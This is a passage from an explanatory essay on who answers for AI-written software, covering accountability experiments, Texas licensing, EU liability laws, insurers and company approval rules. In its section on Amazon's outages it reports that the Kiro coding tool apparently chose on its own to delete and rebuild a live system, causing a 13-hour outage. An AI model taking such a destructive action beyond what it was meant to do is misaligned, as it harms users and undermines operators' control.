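None of the participants in these programming experiments could lose a licence or a house for missing a fault. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked a serious one more. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company and found that many worried about being held responsible for AI-written code. Such worry could make people more careful, but interviews can't show whether it makes them catch more faults.

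Experiments have had mixed results on whether holding people accountable makes them better at checking automated systems. In 2000 Skitka and colleagues told some students that they would have to justify their performance in an interview afterwards. Those who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors than those who didn't. But in a similar 1998 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, telling professional pilots they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt strongly responsible checked more, whatever the researchers told them. Perhaps people who could lose a licence already feel accountable. If so, licensing might affect programmers more than an extra warning affected pilots.

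Fear of blame could also make reviewers reject more changes, good and bad. They would then catch more harmful changes without judging any better, and they would hold up more good ones. A useful study would have to count both the harmful changes caught and the good ones held up.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners, calls for controlled experiments on how statements of ownership affect approval. One such experiment could randomly assign professional reviewers to approve changes anonymously, under their own names, or under their own names with a substantial payment that they lose if they approve a harmful change. Half of each group would have three minutes per change and half would have thirty. Researchers would plant known faults at a realistic rate and record how many the reviewers caught, how many good changes they rejected, and how many reviewers refused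 to sign. Comparing the two time limits would show whether liability improves review even when reviewers have too little time.

The study would be expensive. Suppose liability raised the share of faults caught from 30% to 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, each group would need about:

7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² = 353 planted faults

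If 2% of changes were harmful, each group would have to review about 17,650 changes to encounter 353 faults. That would take nearly 900 hours of skilled work at three minutes per change, or more than 8,800 hours at thirty minutes. It would take even longer to account for the tendency of one person's reviews to resemble each other. The time required helps explain why laboratories use short tasks with many faults.

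A large software firm could run such a test more cheaply by planting faults in work its staff already review, with safeguards to stop the faults reaching customers, and by introducing named approval in randomly chosen teams first. The firm couldn't reproduce the threat of a ruined career, and probably shouldn't try. But if putting reviewers' names and a serious sum of money at stake made no difference to how many faults they caught, it would be hard to argue that a licence would improve checking through fear of punishment alone.

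## Who answers for software today

When a program harms somebody, the company that sold it may have to pay, but the programmer who approved it rarely does. American companies can generally write and sell software without employing a licensed engineer. Texas began licensing software engineers in the late 1990s, but hardly anyone applied.

### The licence few programmers wanted

In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers voted to add software engineering to the fields it licensed. Four years later its website listed 44 licensed software engineers, according to *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers* (Bagert, 2002). No software exam existed yet, but the board could waive its exams for applicants with at least 12 or 16 years of experience, depending on their degree. A 1999 bill to halt the scheme died in committee. Opponents had warned that companies would leave the state, but Bagert,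 who had advised the board, knew of no evidence that any did.

Most programmers had no reason to apply for an engineering licence. The *Texas Engineering Practice Act* exempts a company's staff when they work on the company's own products, and it expressly counts software as a product. IBM, for example, could sell a program whether or not the programmer who wrote it was licensed.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, opposed licensing from the start. In May 1999 its council called the idea premature. A year later the ACM withdrew from a joint committee with another computing society because the committee had become too involved in helping Texas. The council feared that people would take a licence as a guarantee that its holder could produce reliable software, and thought the field knew too little to guarantee that.

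An ACM task force on safety-critical software reached the same conclusion. Its chairs, Knight and Leveson, objected in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002) that every candidate had to pass a general engineering exam that included thermodynamics and fluid mechanics. Licensing exams also took about three years to update, and multiple-choice questions couldn't test whether someone could build a safe system. Even a better exam would have had little effect, because almost everyone who wrote safety-critical software worked for a company or the government and would have been exempt.

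Some of these objections have weakened. The general exam now comes in separate versions for different branches of engineering. Knight and Leveson also asked which of a project's many designers, coders and testers would need a licence, but they had already described how this works in construction, where only the person who authorises the design needs one. A certifying verifier would follow that model. But the exemption for company staff is still an obstacle.

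Texas's board and several engineering societies developed the software exam, but it drew only 81 candidates in its first five sittings, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). For the April 2018 sitting, 19 people registered. NCEES rules require a review when an exam has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in each of two consecutive sittings, and NCEES dropped the software exam after that review. By comparison, Texas alone has more than 69,000 licensed engineers, according to TBPELS, the state's licensing board.

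Isaak, a former president of the IEEE Computer Society, wants the software engineering licensing exam brought back for software that affects health and safety. Isaak's *Get Software Right* compares dropping the exam because too few people took it to giving up on licensing surgeons for the same reason. But surgeons take their exams because they can't lawfully operate without a licence, and programmers face no similar rule.

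### Contracts and courts

Software companies limit much of their liability by contract. A typical licence supplies the program "as is", disclaims any promise that it will work, and caps damages, often at what the customer paid over the previous year. These terms bind the customer, but a stranger injured by the software can still sue for negligence or, in some cases, under product liability law. American courts are much less willing to let people recover purely financial losses this way.

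In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at around $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited its liability to single-digit millions. Delta sued the company rather than the people who wrote or approved the update. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue several claims, including gross negligence, which contractual limits on liability often don't cover.

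Programmers have also escaped malpractice suits, which claim that someone fell below the standards of their profession. Knight and Leveson reported that American courts had consistently refused to apply malpractice to software engineers because theirs wasn't a licensed profession. Licensing could therefore create the personal liability it is supposed to enforce. Knight and Leveson warned that licensed programmers would need insurance, which in some professions already cost as much as $50,000 a year. They also feared that juries and insurers would decide what counts as good engineering.

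### New European laws

The European Union is making software companies liable for more of the harm they cause. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold or put into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). The directive treats software as a product, whether it comes on a device or runs in the cloud, and treats its developer as the manufacturer (passage reproduced by the legal database Lexaris). It exempts open-source software that is not supplied commercially (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's version takes effect on the same date and lets consumers claim for lost data.

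If a hospital's dosing program gives a patient an overdose, the patient can claim compensation from the program's maker without proving that anyone was careless, and no contract can exclude that liability. The patient must still show that the program was defective and caused the injury. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the maker doesn't.

The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a customer whom a payment program charged twice, or let Kohl and Carro's imagined firm recover its $50 million. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent, and that the directive makes the seller of such an agent liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

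The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while Arba Kokalari, a leading centre-right member, said the existing AI Act was enough.

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. They have 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a full notification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). From December 2027, they must also show that their products meet security requirements before selling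 them. A named person then signs a declaration of conformity on the manufacturer's behalf, but the manufacturer takes sole responsibility for it.

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The developer must design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it. The organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments postponed them.

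| EU law | When it applies | Who bears the duty | Role of a named person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturer, including a software developer | None |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Manufacturer | Signs for the company |
| AI Act, human oversight | 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | Developer and the organisation using the system | Oversees the system, but the Act's fines fall on the organisations |

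The AI Act also doesn't cover a program just because AI wrote it. An ordinary payroll program contains no AI system, so the oversight duty wouldn't apply to it even if Claude had written all of it.

### Named people in medicine and banking

Two existing European roles come closer to a certifying verifier. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires companies that make medical devices, including medical software, to have a "person responsible for regulatory compliance", who must ensure that the company properly checks its devices before release. The company may not penalise this person for doing the job properly, and certifiers would need the same kind of protection if they were to refuse a release. But the person doesn't need a licence, doesn't have to examine the code, and can qualify with a relevant degree and one year of suitable experience.

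British banking regulators go further by approving senior managers individually and fining them personally. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customer records to a new computer system, and many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank's main supplier was ready. The bank had already paid a fine of £48.65 million.

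The regulator fined Abarca for relying on a supplier's assurances without enough challenge, though it didn't expect him to have inspected the code. A certifier who relied on an AI agent's report in the same way could fail for the same reason. The case shows that a regulator can punish an individual for a software failure without first licensing programmers. But the senior managers' regime covers a small number of executives, who can't personally approve each release.

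### What insurers exclude

Some insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and the decisions of company directors. It would apply to claims arising from almost any use or development of AI.

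These exclusions don't make an exception for AI output that a person has checked, so hiring a certifier wouldn't restore the cover. If AI wrote most of a company's product, a broad exclusion might leave little of it insured. The standard forms are optional, so their existence doesn't show how many policies contain them.

Other insurers sell cover for AI failures, usually after assessing the system. Munich Re has offered such cover since 2018, and a more recent policy covers ElevenLabs' voice agent. These underwriters base their prices on evidence of how the product performs. They would have reason to require a certifier's signature only if certified software led to fewer or smaller claims, and nobody has the claims data to show that.

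### How the Claude Code team approves changes

Since neither the law nor insurers generally require a named approver, companies set their own rules. The Claude Code team at Anthropic has AI do most of its code review. Before an engineer submits a change, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent that hasn't seen the first one's work reviews the new code. After submission, several agents look for bugs while others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate security review follows, and an unresolved finding from either review blocks the change.

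The team's risk classifier then determines whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people. Some parts of the program always need a person's approval, including billing, the updater and the files that control automatic tests (paddo, 2026, *Claude Reviewing Claude*). An agent's approval never counts as a person's, though the two couldn't be told apart in Bashi AI's records. The automatic checks run again when the team merges the change.

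Wang says the team aims to have at most one human involved in most changes, with no rise in failures. That human can be the author, so a change could reach users without a second person reading it. Agents also do much of the work that follows a review. Osmani (2026) explains in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that by the time the author returns, an agent may have fixed a problem that a reviewer found.

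The team's rule is "You land it, you own it", meaning that whoever merges a change must answer for it. GitHub similarly tells programmers on its blog that they're responsible for code once they commit it, whoever or whatever wrote it. These rules make it clear who has to fix a bug, but they don't make that person liable to customers.

Photoroom's *senior claude reviewer is not a good use of engineering talent* objects to holding engineers accountable for work they can only approve at the end, when the code already exists and rejecting it feels like slowing everyone down. The engineering profession's concept of responsible charge rests on the same principle, that accountability requires control over the work before final approval. Claude Code's engineers have some of that control if they set an agent's task and limits at the start, but the ownership rule would apply to them even if they didn't.

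The team's results are encouraging. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes it merged more than doubled, while the share it had to undo fell by more than 40%. If the number exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would still have undone 20% more changes (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Better AI models may explain part of the improvement. The share of changes undone doesn't reflect security flaws that nobody has noticed yet.

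paddo, a developer who writes under that name, praises the process but objects that every AI reviewer is Claude, so all of them may miss the same bugs. paddo's own programs get a second review from another company's model. Of 51 such reviews that followed a review by Claude, 29 found at least one serious bug. Among them was a refund that a program counted twice, and a flaw that let one user read another's files.

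These figures are rough, as paddo admits. Some of the code had changed between the two reviews, and a single large change accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews with serious findings. Claude judged about a quarter of the second models' findings to be wrong. paddo didn't give the same changes to a fresh copy of Claude, which might also have found many of the bugs. In Sion and April's experiment, a fresh copy of Claude did better than a rival company's model. paddo's advice still takes little effort to follow, and a team could test both options on its own past failures.

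AI reviewers can also keep raising new objections. One Claude Code change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and returns the change to the author to rethink. The team tests its AI reviewer on past incidents and accepts changes to the reviewer only if its score improves. Licensing boards rarely test whether experienced engineers can find known faults, so in this respect the AI reviewer is checked more strictly than a licensed engineer.

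### Who may sign for Linux code

Since 2004, Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, has required anyone who submits a change to its kernel to add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name. The line certifies that they have the right to contribute the code under the project's licence. Linux's developers introduced it after the company SCO claimed to own some of Linux's code.

The kernel's guidance on AI coding assistants forbids AI agents from adding that line, because only a human can legally make the certification. The human who submits AI-assisted code must review all of it, check that it complies with the licence, and take full responsibility for it. The guidance also tells contributors to name the AI tool in an "Assisted-by" line.

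A "Signed-off-by" line on a Linux kernel change resembles an engineer's seal, but the signer certifies where the code came from, not that it's safe. A "Reviewed-by" line records that someone has examined the change and thinks it sound, but under the kernel's rules the reviewer doesn't guarantee that it will work. If a kernel bug shut down a hospital's computers, neither line would make the signer liable in the way that Jack Gillum was for the Hyatt's walkways.

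Each of the kernel's maintainers is in charge of part of the code and can reject a change from any company, however large. Many maintainers work for technology companies, but when they reject a programmer's change, that programmer's employer usually can't overrule them. Contributors who repeatedly submit bad code lose the maintainers' trust, which can make it hard to get later work accepted.

### Amazon's outages

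In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending, failed for 13 hours in one region of mainland China. LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) relays reports that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had decided to fix a problem by deleting and rebuilding the whole system the service ran on. Insiders said Kiro had made the decision by itself. Amazon blamed human error in setting access controls, which had given the engineer using Kiro broader permissions than intended, and said the same could have happened with any tool. It then required peer review for access to live systems.

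Both accounts could be true. If Kiro chose to delete the system and the controls let it, better controls would have stopped it, but a human engineer with the same access might not have made that choice. The incident also differed from a bug in AI-written code because Kiro was acting on a running service, so a code reviewer might never have had anything to approve.

Amazon's shopping site then had several failures, including one of about six hours on 5 March 2026. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed parts of the newspaper's reporting, saying that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them. According to Business Insider, Amazon also began a 90-day programme that required two people to review changes to about 335 important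 systems. The two-person rule would also cover code written by people, which fits Amazon's explanation that its controls were too weak.

Requiring a senior engineer's approval as well as a junior's could catch some mistakes, because the senior may understand the wider system better. But it would add work for the people whose time is scarcest. A survey by the code-checking company Sonar, which LeadDev cites, found that 96% of developers didn't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, while only 48% always checked it before committing it. The second approval may add little if the senior engineer assumes that the junior has already checked the code.

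### How these approvals compare with a seal

| Practice | Legal force | Power to refuse | Personal penalty | Independence from employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's seal | The law requires it for many building plans | Engineer must refuse to seal work done without responsible charge | Fine, lawsuit or loss of licence | Often an employee, but answers to a state board |
| Claude Code approval | Company rule | Yes, where the team requires a person | Whatever the employer decides | None |
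| Linux sign-off and review | Legal statement about the right to contribute the code | Strong, for maintainers | Lost trust, and possibly a copyright claim | Substantial, for maintainers |
| Amazon's reported senior approval | Company rule | Yes, unless a manager overrules it | Whatever the employer decides | None |

Engineers and programmers differ most when an employer wants to release something the approver thinks is dangerous. An engineer can cite a legal duty to refuse, and would risk losing a licence by giving in. A programmer at Anthropic or Amazon may work for a manager who welcomes objections, but the company can change its approval rules whenever it likes. The seal doesn't make an engineer fully independent, though, because refusing can still mean losing a job or a client.

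### What would create a certifying verifier

Making companies liable for more harm won't by itself lead them to adopt licensed sign-off for software. Under the new Product Liability Directive, an injured patient can already claim from the company, which has far more money than any employee. The company has good reason to keep evidence and improve its tests, but a programmer's signature does little to reduce what it might have to pay.

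A legal ban on releasing certain software without a qualified person's approval would create the role. Texas may already have the power to introduce such a ban. The exemption in the Texas Legislature's act allows the licensing board to require that a licensed engineer design and seal certain manufactured products used by the public, if public safety requires it. Because the same section counts software as a manufactured product, the board could probably apply this requirement to the software in radiation machines, for example. The act was still in force in January 2026, according to TBPELS's *Texas Engineering and Land Surveying Practice Acts and Rules* (2026).

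A software company would probably challenge such a rule in court. The board would have to decide how an engineer could have responsible charge of code that agents wrote, and where to find enough qualified engineers. The act also allows a smaller step. An engineer designing a water treatment plant, for example, may require the maker of a product built into the plant to have the product's specifications sealed. This could create some demand for licensed software engineers without a new rule.

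The European Union could build on its medical device law by requiring the person responsible for compliance to approve the requirements and safety evidence for each major release, and by letting a regulator disqualify anyone who signed carelessly. The law already bans penalising that person, which would give some protection to someone who refused to sign.

Insurers could also create the role by covering AI-written software only when an independent, named person has approved it. But a company can go without insurance unless the law or its customers require it, and a certifier would have to save the company more than they cost. If a policy cost $200,000 a year without a certifier and $120,000 with one, the $80,000 saving wouldn't pay the median American software developer's salary of $133,080, let alone that of a senior specialist with their own insurance. It could pay for a few weeks of an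 outside certifier's time, so the first certifiers to emerge this way might work for inspection firms that serve many companies.
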